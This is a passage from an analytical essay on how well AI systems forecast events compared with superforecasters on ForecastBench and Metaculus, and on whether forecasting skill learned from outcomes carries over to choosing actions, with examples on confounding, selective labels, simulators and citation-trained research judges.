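A program writes 250 dataset questions by filling in templates from public statistics. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in a coming 30-day period than its recent average, and another whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a world record a month later. FRI takes the other 250, the market questions, from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One asked whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by a certain date, and another whether a human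 would set foot on Mars by 2030. For these, models on the main leaderboard also see the market's forecast from about ten days earlier.

FRI considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because they often concern one-off events. Dataset questions mostly reward looking up figures and calculating how often something happens, tasks that suit a computer.

Forecasters on ForecastBench answer different sets of questions, so FRI adjusts each Brier score for how hard the questions were. It then converts the result to the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), on which always answering 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the scores as of autumn 2026. Superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, typically score 68.9, which is closer to the score for always answering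 50% than to a perfect score. Someone who gave 68.9% to the correct answer every time would score the same. The best AI system scored 68.8, ordinary people average 62.8, and general models with no special tuning scored just over 61. The equivalent Brier scores are about 0.097 for the superforecasters and the best AI system, and 0.138 for ordinary people.

In October 2025, the best model on the ForecastBench leaderboard was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend and projected that models would catch up in November 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026, four months before the projected date. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current news and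 combines forecasts from several models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

FRI claims that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, which means that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these is clear evidence of a difference, but a comparison based on few questions can easily miss a real one.

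FRI wrote that the results fit parity better than an AI lead, and that further results could change the rankings. It had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and the statistical adjustment that links them to today's questions grows less reliable with time. It planned to collect new ones in autumn 2026. In October, Harford reported that FRI was still gathering human forecasts.

### Professionals against bots at Metaculus

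The forecasting site Metaculus runs a series of tournaments called FutureEval. In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, answered 99 of the same questions. To form a bot team, Metaculus picked the ten bots with the best results on the other questions, so that luck on the shared questions could not get a bot onto the team. It then combined each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median.

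For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bots' probability of what happened / professionals' probability of what happened).

A score of −20 means roughly that the bots gave 41% to something the professionals gave 50%. Zero is a tie.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Did the professionals clearly win? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
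| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer figures come from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A lead of 0.26 points is like the difference between giving 50% and 49.9% to what happened. The p-value was 0.935, so two equal teams would show a lead at least that large about 94% of the time. That p-value implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way. Either team could be somewhat better, but a gap of 18 or 20 points, as in early 2025, is very unlikely.

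When forecasters were ranked individually, four of the ten human professionals beat every bot in the summer. Professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

People and bots also compete against each other in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that an AI system from the company Preseen came third in spring 2026, and that in August AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first. De Neufville works with Preseen, but he calls these results closer to exhibition matches than to a strict comparison. A year earlier, he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

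### Whether the human baseline is fair

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied to FRI within weeks in *Not So Fast*, which objects that AI systems keep improving while the human scores come from a single exercise in July 2024. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research on forecasting tournaments has found that teams do better than individuals.

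FRI answers the first objection by adjusting scores for difficulty. In its simulations, rankings based on adjusted scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the true order of the forecasters, against 0.64 for unadjusted ones. That is good evidence that the adjustment works when its assumptions hold, but simulations can't measure how well superforecasters would do today, now that they can use AI. The second objection is only partly right. ForecastBench compares AI systems with the median of the superforecasters' predictions, which is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasters. But the median leaves out any accuracy they would have gained by talking to one another.

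The adjustment also means that only scores from the same day can be compared. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6 with the same forecasts, because the scale shifts with the difficulty of all the questions on the leaderboard.

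FutureEval avoids most of these problems. Its professionals answer the same new questions as the bots each season, have three days for each one, and can read and discuss one another's forecasts. In July, Good Judgment itself praised Metaculus for keeping its human scores up to date, and cited Metaculus's finding that professionals had won every season "by a large margin". But the spring results, which Metaculus published in September, showed that the margin had nearly disappeared. The objection to a frozen baseline is sound, but FutureEval's better comparison leads to much the same conclusion.

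Good Judgment's complaint about the questions is harder to dismiss. FRI's own examples of market questions include whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A forecaster with a database can do well on both. Good Judgment's clients tend to ask about new geopolitical situations, for which there is little data. FutureEval's questions are more varied, and one asked whether the US government would be treating Anthropic as a supply chain risk on May 1, 2026. But FutureEval's questions still settle within months and need a clear answer, as do the questions used to fine-tune models for forecasting.

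AI itself may be one subject on which past data misleads forecasters. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the best people and the best AI systems have both underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. One surprise can't show that the 5% estimate was wrong, but repeated surprises in the same direction suggest a shared error. Comparing forecasters only with each other won't reveal an error they share.

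The AI systems' lead could also be luck. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a superforecaster from FRI's survey on when AI would beat them, who pointed out that FRI tests many AI systems every two weeks, so one will eventually pass the human score by chance. Chance isn't a good explanation for the lead on dataset questions, where 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in FRI's early results by July 2026. It is a more plausible explanation for the lead on market questions, where only Cassi's system and one anonymous entry were ahead.

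### Copying the market price

A model that sees a market's forecast can repeat it, and GPT-4.5 came close to doing so. Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between its forecasts and the market prices it was shown. It matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions and typically differed from it by half a percentage point. Good Judgment objects that FRI's July announcement didn't mention this problem, and that nobody had examined whether the newer leading models forecast independently.

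FRI had already disclosed in the October 2025 post that models were copying market prices. It added that copying is not the best strategy, because a model that can search could find a price ten days newer. FRI also keeps a second leaderboard for models that see no prices and have no tools. Brier scores for market questions on that board were improving by 0.036 a year, compared with 0.015 on the main board, so general models were getting better at forecasting and not just at copying.

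Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested whether any forecaster on ForecastBench is more accurate than the market price. Of 527 sets of forecasts, each with at least 50 settled market questions, 442 were clearly less accurate. None was clearly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests, some of which would succeed by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, with Brier scores 0.022 and 0.017 better than the market's and uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017.

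Dominus thinks this treatment is fair because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That reason is sound for the superforecasters, who were FRI's standard of comparison from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi, because FRI singled out Cassi's system for scoring so well, probably on many of the same questions.

But the test was harder than Dominus's summary suggests. The summary refers to the price forecasters were given, but the calculation uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which was about ten days newer and had a better Brier score (0.077 against 0.084). A model that copied the price it was given would get a Brier Index of 70.9 on market questions. About a quarter of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored higher, including the superforecasters at 75.6 and Cassi's system at 76.6. Some of the others may have been lucky, but it would be wrong to conclude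 that no system adds anything to the price in its instructions.

The 2024 forecasts can't settle much, because in the same data only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have an answer so far. From the ranges Dominus gives, Cassi's system could be anywhere from 0.029 better than the superforecasters on market questions to 0.020 worse. GPT-4.5 was also 0.020 worse overall in 2025, when FRI still described the superforecasters as ahead.

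FRI also runs simple versions of models twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without. Dominus calculates that they typically score 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than answering 50% every time. Even with the price, they did worse than if they had repeated it unchanged. But these versions can't read the news, so the leading systems may not depend on the price as much.

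Agreement with the market doesn't prove copying either. On half of the market questions, the price is within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so a competent forecaster working independently would often give a similar forecast. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and one of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

Outside ForecastBench, Good Judgment describes a Financial Times comparison of an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. The AI did about as well as the market, and its written reasoning mentioned relying on market-based trackers. Superforecasters did better than both in September 2025, when they put a rate cut at 100%, the market was in the low 90s, and the AI dipped below 90%. But this is thin evidence of better judgment. Saying 100% instead of 92% improves the Brier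 score by only 0.0064 when the event happens, and gives the worst possible score when it doesn't. The Federal Reserve has only eight scheduled meetings a year, so it would take a long time to tell whether the superforecasters were more skilled or just bolder.

*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) reports that a model less accurate than the market can still improve a forecast that combines the two, if its disagreements with the market tend to correct the market's errors. The corrections are smaller in markets with more participants, presumably because those participants have left less to correct. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) tested this approach on markets where people bet on which words companies will use in their earnings calls. The model was given the market price and revised it using other evidence. A cautious mixture of the price and the revised forecast was consistently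 more accurate than the price alone, which couldn't have happened if the model had only copied the price.

### What these forecasts show about learning

If general models forecast about as well as professionals without being trained on the outcomes of events, they must have acquired the skill some other way. Mantic wrote in March 2026 that the most successful approach in forecasting tournaments had been to combine a general model, such as Gemini 3 or GPT-5, with good research on each question. To its knowledge, nobody had trained those models specifically for forecasting. Mantic's own system used this approach in the fall 2025 Metaculus Cup and beat both the combined forecast of the site's users and most of the professionals.

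Metaculus's spring results also suggest that much of a bot's performance comes from the general model it uses. Metaculus ran 65 of its own bots with the same short instructions, and most of them differed only in the model. The best one, which used GPT-5.1, came 18th of 173. Among the outside developers who answered a survey, the ten with the best results all used GPT-5.2 or a later version. Alexander estimates that general models are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems.

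Systems built on general models caught up with the professionals and superforecasters, even though the models apparently had no practice with scored forecasts and the forecasters had years of it. This is a serious problem for the view that judgment must be learned from consequences, at least where judgment means assigning probabilities.

"Apparently" is important because developers publish little about what they train on, and Mantic could only report what it knew. xAI and Google DeepMind both care enough about forecasting to have entered ForecastBench, and either could have trained a model on settled questions without announcing it.

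Developers also train general models with reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming. This gives a model no feedback about elections or wars, but it may teach habits that forecasters need, such as trying a second approach or noticing a contradiction. When Metaculus tested eight models at a standard setting and at one that allowed more reasoning, all eight scored higher with more reasoning. GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 with more reasoning and 4.6 at the standard setting. Since reinforcement learning is a large part of what makes long reasoning useful, training on text alone can't explain the models' forecasting record. Still, reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming can't have taught a model how often ceasefires break down, so it most likely learned that from text or looked it up.

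Letting a system look things up complicates the question further, because it can then use recorded outcomes while it forecasts, even if no outcome ever affected its training. Asked whether a bill will pass, for example, it can search for similar bills and count how many passed. De Neufville thinks looking things up is AI's main advantage. He believes its judgment is generally worse than people's, but people often rely on judgment because proper analysis would take too long. An AI system can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. The more facts a system finds, the less it has to judge, so a good score may reflect its research more than its judgment.

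Research is probably not the whole explanation. Metaculus tested DeepSeek-R1 with several search tools and with no research at all. The version that used the news service AskNews scored higher than the one without research, but not by enough to rule out luck. The test was small and the model was an older one, but the result suggests that extra articles don't always improve a model's forecasts, and that the model has to pick out the ones that matter.

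At least one competitor, Torchcast, trains its own models. It told FRI that it combines them with commercial ones, and its three entries led FRI's early results on dataset questions in July 2026. FRI did not report what Torchcast trains its models on, but questions with known outcomes would be an obvious choice. The leaderboards may therefore mix systems that have learned from outcomes with systems that have not, and outsiders often can't tell which is which.

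Outcomes also help people choose between systems. The near-tie in summer 2026 was between the professionals and the ten best bots, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Metaculus needed settled questions to identify those ten. Developers could also revise their bots during the spring season as results came in. As with Goldberg's psychologists, someone had to know the right answers to identify the good judges. A user who trusts a forecasting system because of its record is relying on outcomes, whatever the system learned from.

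### Isolating the effect of training on outcomes

Rankings can't show what training on outcomes adds, because the ranked systems differ in too many other ways. A trained system may also use a newer model, search more thoroughly or combine more forecasts. Isolating the effect requires comparing two copies of the same model, one trained on the outcomes of several thousand events and the other left as it was. Both would get the same research, without market prices, and forecast the same events before they happened.

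Mantic's before-and-after test of gpt-oss-120b, described earlier, comes closest to this because the model had the same research both times. However, the test used events that were already over.

Two more comparisons would make the result easier to interpret. In the first, the researchers would leave the model as it is and correct its probabilities with a simple formula fitted to the outcomes. If this did as well as the trained copy, training would have improved only the model's calibration. In the second, they would train a copy to match the market's price on each question instead of the outcome. If that copy did just as well, the model could have learned the same thing from people's opinions.

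The test wouldn't need to be very large. Roughly 330 settled questions would give an 80% chance of detecting a 0.01 improvement in Brier score from training, if the gap between the two copies' scores varies from question to question about as much as the gap between the superforecasters' and the market's did. ForecastBench releases 500 questions every two weeks, although many questions about the same war or election would provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones.

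All four copies would start from a model already trained to solve problems in mathematics and code. To find out how much of the forecasting skill comes from text, researchers would also need to test a copy saved at the end of pretraining, giving it the same research and a few worked examples of how to answer. If that copy scored well, it would be much stronger evidence that the skill came from text, because its only feedback would have been on how well it predicted the next piece of text. A poor score would be harder to interpret, since the model may have learned what usually happens but reason too badly to use it.

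## Whether skill at forecasting carries over to choosing actions

AI systems now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best human forecasters, but forecasting doesn't require choosing an action. Someone making a decision needs to compare what would follow from each option. They can take only one, so they never see how the others would have turned out.

The rule given earlier for when to act took it for granted that acting prevents the bad event. Often it only makes the event less likely. If *p*₀ is the probability of the event without the action, *p*₁ the probability with it, *b* the cost of the event and *a* the cost of the action, then acting is worthwhile when

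(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *b* > *a*.

Suppose again that an extra day in hospital costs 1 and a return costs 10. A patient with advanced heart failure has a 40% chance of returning, which an extra day would lower to 38%. A patient who has just started a blood thinner has a 15% chance, which an extra day would lower to 3%. The extra day reduces the expected cost of a return by 0.2 for the heart patient and 1.2 for the other, so only the patient on the blood thinner should stay. A hospital with one spare bed and an accurate forecast of who will return would probably keep the heart patient instead, because that patient is more likely to return.

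### When the records point the wrong way

Learning from outcomes can even get the direction of an effect wrong. Suppose doctors treat 80 of 100 severe patients and 20 of 100 mild ones, with these results:

| Patients | Survived with treatment | Survived without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 48 of 80 (60%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Mild | 19 of 20 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| All | 67 of 100 (67%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |

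Treatment helps both groups, yet treated patients die more often because doctors mostly treat people already in danger. Severity affects both who gets treated and who survives, which is the confounding described earlier. To find the treatment's effect, one has to apply each group's survival rates, with and without treatment, to all the patients in that group. If doctors treated everyone, (60% + 95%) / 2 = 77.5% would survive, and if they treated nobody, 65% would. The treatment therefore raises survival by 12.5 percentage points, although the totals make it appear to lower survival by 13.

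A model that doesn't know how ill the patients are would get its best Brier score by forecasting a 67% chance of survival for treated patients and 80% for the rest. These forecasts would be perfectly calibrated as long as the doctors kept choosing whom to treat in the same way. But if the hospital took them as advice and stopped treating people, the number of survivors would fall from 147 of the 200 patients to 130. If it treated everyone, 155 would survive. Further training on the same outcomes wouldn't help, because the figures are already correct as forecasts.

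A model can avoid confusing the effect of a treatment with the effect of the illness that prompted it if it learns why doctors treated some patients and not others. Language models have an advantage over a formula fitted to a few columns of figures, because doctors often write down their reasons and a language model can read them. But if a doctor treated someone because of a grey face and cold hands and never recorded them, the model can't separate the two effects from the notes.

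### Options that leave no outcome

In that example, some patients of each kind went untreated, so treated and untreated patients could be compared. Many decisions leave no outcome to observe. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that wanted to use machine learning for small loans. Its repayment records covered only people whom a loan officer had approved. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Their example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant will fail to appear only if the judge releases them.

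Suppose loan officers approve 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 48 of them (8%) default. A model would approve 650, including 550 of the same people, of whom 33 defaulted. The officers rejected the other 100, so nobody knows whether they would have repaid. The model's default rate could be anywhere from about 5%, if they all repaid, to about 20%, if they all defaulted, so we can't tell from the records whether the model is better than the officers.

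Training on records of past loans is also risky. Loan officers may lend to people without steady jobs only when something in the interview reassures them, and 95% of those borrowers may repay. A model that is given only the application forms could learn that people without steady jobs are excellent borrowers, and lend to those the officers were right to reject. Like the loan records, written text lacks the results of rejected options, such as how a merger would have turned out had the board approved it.

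Lakkaraju and colleagues avoid part of the problem with a method called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and a strict judge who hears similar cases releases 80 of 100. A model picks the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to keep in jail. Court records already show what the remaining 80 did after release, so researchers can compare them with the strict judge's 80. The method can't test a model that would release people whom even the lenient judge jailed.

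Bail suits this kind of work because judges make millions of bail decisions a year, and each depends on a fairly concrete prediction of what the defendant would do if released (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, 2018). But a judge may notice something in court that isn't in the file. Researchers can then establish only a range for how well an algorithm would do, unless they make further assumptions, according to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026).

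An experiment can narrow the uncertainty. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues that applies when cases are randomly assigned to loan officers with or without a model's advice. Both groups then get about the same number of applicants who would default. If the officers with advice approve eight fewer of these applicants, they must have turned down about eight more, even though nobody sees those eight default. Researchers can therefore compare the two groups on both kinds of mistake, lending to people who default and refusing people who would have repaid. But the experiment tests officers who receive advice, so the answer for a model that decides alone is still only a range.

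### When a model takes its own choice as evidence

A model that has learned from experts' decisions can go wrong in another way once it starts making its own. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. In the records of the expert's choices, every opened box therefore contains a prize. Now the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is. It picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, when the true chance is 50%. In symbols,

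P(prize in box 1 | expert opens box 1) = 1, but P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = ½.

The word *do* marks an action that someone takes without the knowledge that normally guides it. The expert's choice is evidence about where the prize is, but the model's isn't, because the model acts without the expert's knowledge. Ortega and colleagues conclude that a system can't learn anything from its own actions, only from their effects.

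A language model that drafts discharge notes could make the same mistake. In the notes it learned from, "discharge home" usually meant that a doctor had examined the patient and thought them well enough to leave. When the model writes those words itself, nobody has examined the patient, but it may still predict that the patient is unlikely to return. This may also be why models are more confident in answers presented as their own, though that is a guess.

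The problem disappears if the model has all the information the expert acted on. Ortega and colleagues add that the available information is often enough for this, and that suitable training can make a model treat its own actions differently from other people's.

### Conditional forecasts and causal ones

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if some event happens. Someone making a decision usually wants a causal forecast, which estimates what would change if they caused that event. Confounding can make the two forecasts differ, and people who ask a model about a decision may not notice.

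*Introducing Decision Forecasts*, a post by FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, reports that Claude Opus 5 estimated a 62% chance of an AI-caused event doing more than $1 billion of damage if the US passed a law before the end of 2026 pausing the training of the most advanced AI, and an 8% chance if it didn't. The model gave the law only a 1.5% chance of passing, and its explanation was that Congress would pass it only after a severe shock, which would probably do the damage as well. The higher estimate therefore reflects the shock rather than any harm from the pause. These may be good conditional forecasts, but a senator who took them as advice would vote against the pause for no good reason.

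FutureSearch tries to get causal answers by telling the model to imagine it is advising someone who is about to decide, and to forecast the result of each option separately as a hypothetical. The company recommends this only when a specific person will decide soon, supplies the background and can't easily reverse the decision, as when a foundation makes a grant. This seems sensible, but the company's post doesn't compare any of these forecasts with the measured effect of a decision.

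Alexander describes a more laborious approach. A model forecasts every combination of circumstances that might matter, such as whether the economy was already weak before an election, and then compares combinations that differ only in who won. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but manageable for an AI. This is the same correction as separating the severe patients from the mild ones, and it fails in the same way if the list of circumstances omits something important.

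Models also seem worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Alexander reports that FRI found a significant gap about a year before his November 2026 article, apparently because models at the time didn't fully understand conditional questions. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought models were still behind the best superforecasters on these questions.

### Replaying a world with one change

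FRI uses a computer game to get the missing outcomes. In Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization, several civilisations found cities, make discoveries and fight wars. Researchers can save a game, change one thing and play on from the same point, so they can see what follows with and without the change. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, proposed a similar test for human forecasters in 2017.

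In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) tried two changes to a civilisation: switching its government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. All nine models improved slightly when told about the change, but the researchers call this a demonstration rather than a full test.

A larger study, *ForecastBench-Sim: Forecasting Simulated Worlds* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. The researchers played eight games of Freeciv to turn 60, then continued each one 1,000 times with different luck. They used the share of continuations in which an event happened as its probability, so one unlikely outcome couldn't distort a model's score. Each of 24 models read a report on the game at turn 60 and made a forecast. The researchers then revealed one true fact about what happened later and let the model revise its answer. This tested conditional forecasting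 but not causal forecasting, because nobody altered the game.

When the fact should have moved the forecast by more than five percentage points, the models moved it in the right direction about nine times in ten. But they often moved it by the wrong amount, and on average their revised forecasts were no better than the original ones. A forecast's score was its squared distance from the true probability. The revised forecasts averaged 0.119, equivalent to being 34 percentage points off every time. Ignoring the fact and forecasting the rate at which such events happened in the other games would have scored 0.064, and no model did better.

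Most of the models' error came from being bad at forecasting Freeciv in general, rather than from the conditional questions. A forecaster who knew each event's true probability at turn 60 and ignored the new fact would have scored 0.015. The researchers had also requested the lowest reasoning setting each model allowed, and more reasoning helped every model in the Metaculus test described earlier.

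For causal questions, Lee and colleagues used an epidemic simulator. The models read about an outbreak among 5,000 people up to day 20 and forecast the number of new infections by day 40 or 60. They also forecast it assuming that 25%, 50% or 90% of people would receive a vaccine on day 21 that cut the chance of infection at each exposure by 95%. In the vaccine scenarios, all 23 models compared did much better than a baseline that ignored the vaccine. Their average error was about 0.7 on the researchers' scale, against 2.86 for the baseline, and more capable models tended to do better.

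This is an easy case of causal forecasting, because people have written a lot about vaccines and the question stated how well this one worked. Without the vaccine, only 7 of 24 models beat a standard set of epidemic equations that used only the same report. Greater capability may not always help. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that more capable models made worse forecasts of quantities that grow faster and faster but may suddenly change course.

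### Predicting the results of real experiments

Randomised experiments allow a test on real people. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, including in ways nobody recorded, so the difference in their outcomes is a consequence of the treatment.

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 play the participants in 70 American survey experiments and compared its answers under the different treatments. Across 476 effects, its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real results, at least as good as human forecasters' predictions. However, correlation doesn't measure whether the predicted effects are the right size. A model that predicted every effect to be twice its real size would still have a perfect correlation, but someone using it to choose programmes would pay for many that weren't worth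 the money.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested how well models forecast the size of effects. Six models read the plans that economists had registered for their studies, nearly all randomised, and forecast each effect without web access. The results came out after the models' knowledge cutoffs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 862 questions from 21 papers with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, which is less than 3 percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome that half of people reach. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for predicting no effect every time and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. The models also estimated their own uncertainty fairly well. For five of the six, the ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained 75 to 83%.

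These are probably the best results so far on predicting consequences. The models most likely predict well because their training text includes many published experiments. But the average effect of unrelated programmes is a fairly weak baseline, and an economist who knew the subject might beat it too. Vivalt also warns that studies with detailed plans may be the easiest to predict. The economists had already decided which treatments were worth testing, which is a large part of choosing well.

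*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results from older or smaller models, which simulated each participant in two trials that encouraged COVID-19 vaccination. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among the participants set aside for testing. Four models fine-tuned on related trials and surveys estimated the effect at 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

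The researchers then fine-tuned the models on data from a fifth of each trial's participants. The predicted vaccination rates became fairly accurate, but the predicted effects mostly followed chance results in that small sample. In Sweden, the payment had raised vaccination by only 1.6 points in the sample, and the models trained on it alone predicted increases of 1.6 to 2.8 points. Across both trials, the models' errors were no easier to distinguish from chance than those of a forecast that nothing would work. The trials were too small for this test to detect a modest amount of skill.

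Even so, those models predicted which Swedes would get vaccinated better than the overall rates did, using people's answers about their attitudes to vaccines. A model can predict this well while missing the effect of the payment because that effect barely changes the Brier score. A model that misses a 5-point effect is off by 5 points for each person who received the payment, which worsens its expected score by only 0.05² = 0.0025. Knowing people's attitudes improved the score by about 0.03, more than ten times as much. Training on outcomes therefore strongly rewards a model for learning who is likely to get vaccinated but hardly rewards it for learning what would persuade the others, which a health service needs to know when deciding how to spend its budget.

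The two studies' results may differ partly because they used different models and partly because they asked different questions. Vivalt asked newer models for the effect itself, so they could draw on training data about similar experiments. Batistoni and colleagues had to subtract one simulated vaccination rate from another, and a small error in either rate can hide a small effect. Anyone consulting a model about a decision would probably do better to ask directly what difference each option makes.

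### Agents that try the alternatives

An agent working on a copy of a website can return to the same situation and try something else, which a hospital can't do. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, used this to improve on imitating experts. They started with records of experts doing tasks such as shopping online, planning trips and finding objects in a simulated house. At each step, the agent tried several actions the expert hadn't taken, and the researchers recorded what happened next. On a flight-booking site, for example, the agent might enter an invalid date and get an error message.

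They used these records in two ways, neither of which needs a reward. In one, the agent learned to predict the result of each action before it learned to copy the expert. In the other, it compared the results of the expert's action with those of its own, wrote an explanation of why the expert's was better, and trained on the explanation together with the expert's action.

Both methods beat plain imitation in all eight environments, with three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The gains ranged from under 1 percentage point on a search task to 18 points on a shopping site. The 8-billion-parameter model's success rate at planning trips rose from 17% to 32% when it trained on explanations. On more realistic copies of websites, though, no version of the three models completed more than 9% of the tasks.

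In one comparison, training on explanations helped only when they drew on the observed results of alternative actions. On the shopping site, the 8-billion-parameter model succeeded 47% of the time after imitation and 58% after training on explanations based on those results. When the model explained the expert's actions without trying any alternatives, success fell to 25%. An explanation written without seeing what the other actions lead to can be false, and the agent still learns from it. Many of the reasons people record for their decisions have the same weakness, because the writer never saw the results of the alternative.

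This is good evidence for Sutton's view that a learner gains from seeing what its own actions lead to. But the agents still depended on people's judgment, because an agent can't learn from an error message which goals to pursue, and the explanations were always based on the assumption that the expert had chosen best. Zhang and colleagues found that explanations became less useful when the agent tried many alternatives, partly because some of those alternatives also worked.

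Some of the agents then went through ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward for success. Agents that had first tried alternatives did better than those that had only imitated, and a model that had skipped both stages did worst. These results fit Patel's compromise, in which imitation provides a start and experience improves on it, better than they fit Sutton's rejection of that compromise.

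### What carries over from a simulator

Some of this learning carried over to new settings. When Zhang and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter model on household tasks unlike those in its training, it succeeded 78% of the time if it had learned to predict results and 63% if it had only learned to imitate. But these tasks took place in the same simulator, so the experiments don't show that practice at household tasks would help an agent with very different work, such as planning a hospital discharge.

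Researchers may learn more from simulators about a model's existing skill. Lee and colleagues found that models' rankings across the three simulated worlds closely matched their rankings on Metaculus's FutureEval (a correlation of 0.90), though not on ForecastBench (0.37). Much of the agreement could reflect general ability, since models that are good at most things tend to do well on both. At least one fault, underestimating the chance of high values, also appeared outside the simulator. In long-range Freeciv forecasts, 56% of outcomes exceeded levels that models had given only a 25% chance of being exceeded. In forecasts of historical measles outbreaks in the US, 82% did.

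To correct the shared fault, Lee and colleagues suggest training models on simulated worlds, which can supply endless rare events and show what happens under each option in a choice. They say nobody has yet tested whether the improvement would carry over to real forecasts. In their June study, they also say that Freeciv's computer players follow fixed rules, so skill against them may not carry over to people who adapt.

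An agent can also learn its simulator's mistakes, as the shopping chatbots could. If a hospital built a simulator from the records of the 200 patients without accounting for severity, an agent could practise on it millions of times, see the simulated result of every action, and still learn to withhold a treatment that saves lives.

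## Judgments whose results take years

Trainers are most tempted to use simulators when real results take longest. In the landfill example, the board voted in 1998 and the wells had gone bad by 2007, and no trainer can wait nine years to score one decision. Scientists face a milder version of this problem when they commit months of work to an idea before knowing whether it will succeed. Researchers have used two delayed signals, a paper's citation count and a method's performance in tests, to train models to choose between research ideas.

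### Learning from citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained models on citations in three stages.

1. They paired papers from the same subfield and roughly the same date, and labelled the one with more citations as the better paper. They kept only pairs that differed by at least 8 citations and by 30% of the higher count. About 2.1 million papers published up to 2024 gave them 720,341 pairs.
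2. They trained a model called Scientific Judge to read both titles and abstracts, reason in writing and pick the paper with more citations. It earned 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. They used a version of the judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, which reads a paper and proposes a follow-up study. The Thinker wrote several proposals at a time, the judge compared every pair, and each proposal's reward was the share of comparisons it won.

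In testing, the judge compared each pair in both orders and had to be right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. Training raised the accuracy of the 30-billion-parameter judge from 69.7% to 82.7% on 1,000 pairs. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training, though its training data may have included information about the success of some of the papers. On 904 pairs of papers from 2025, the judge improved from 71.7% to 83.1%. The cleanest test used 194 pairs published after the release of the judge's base model, where it improved from 69.6% to 81.4%.

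### What citations measure

Tong and colleagues want to predict a paper's citations over all future years. But they counted the citations of the 2025 papers in July 2026, when those papers were about 7 to 19 months old, so the test measured how other scientists first received them. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers get few citations early on and become influential much later.

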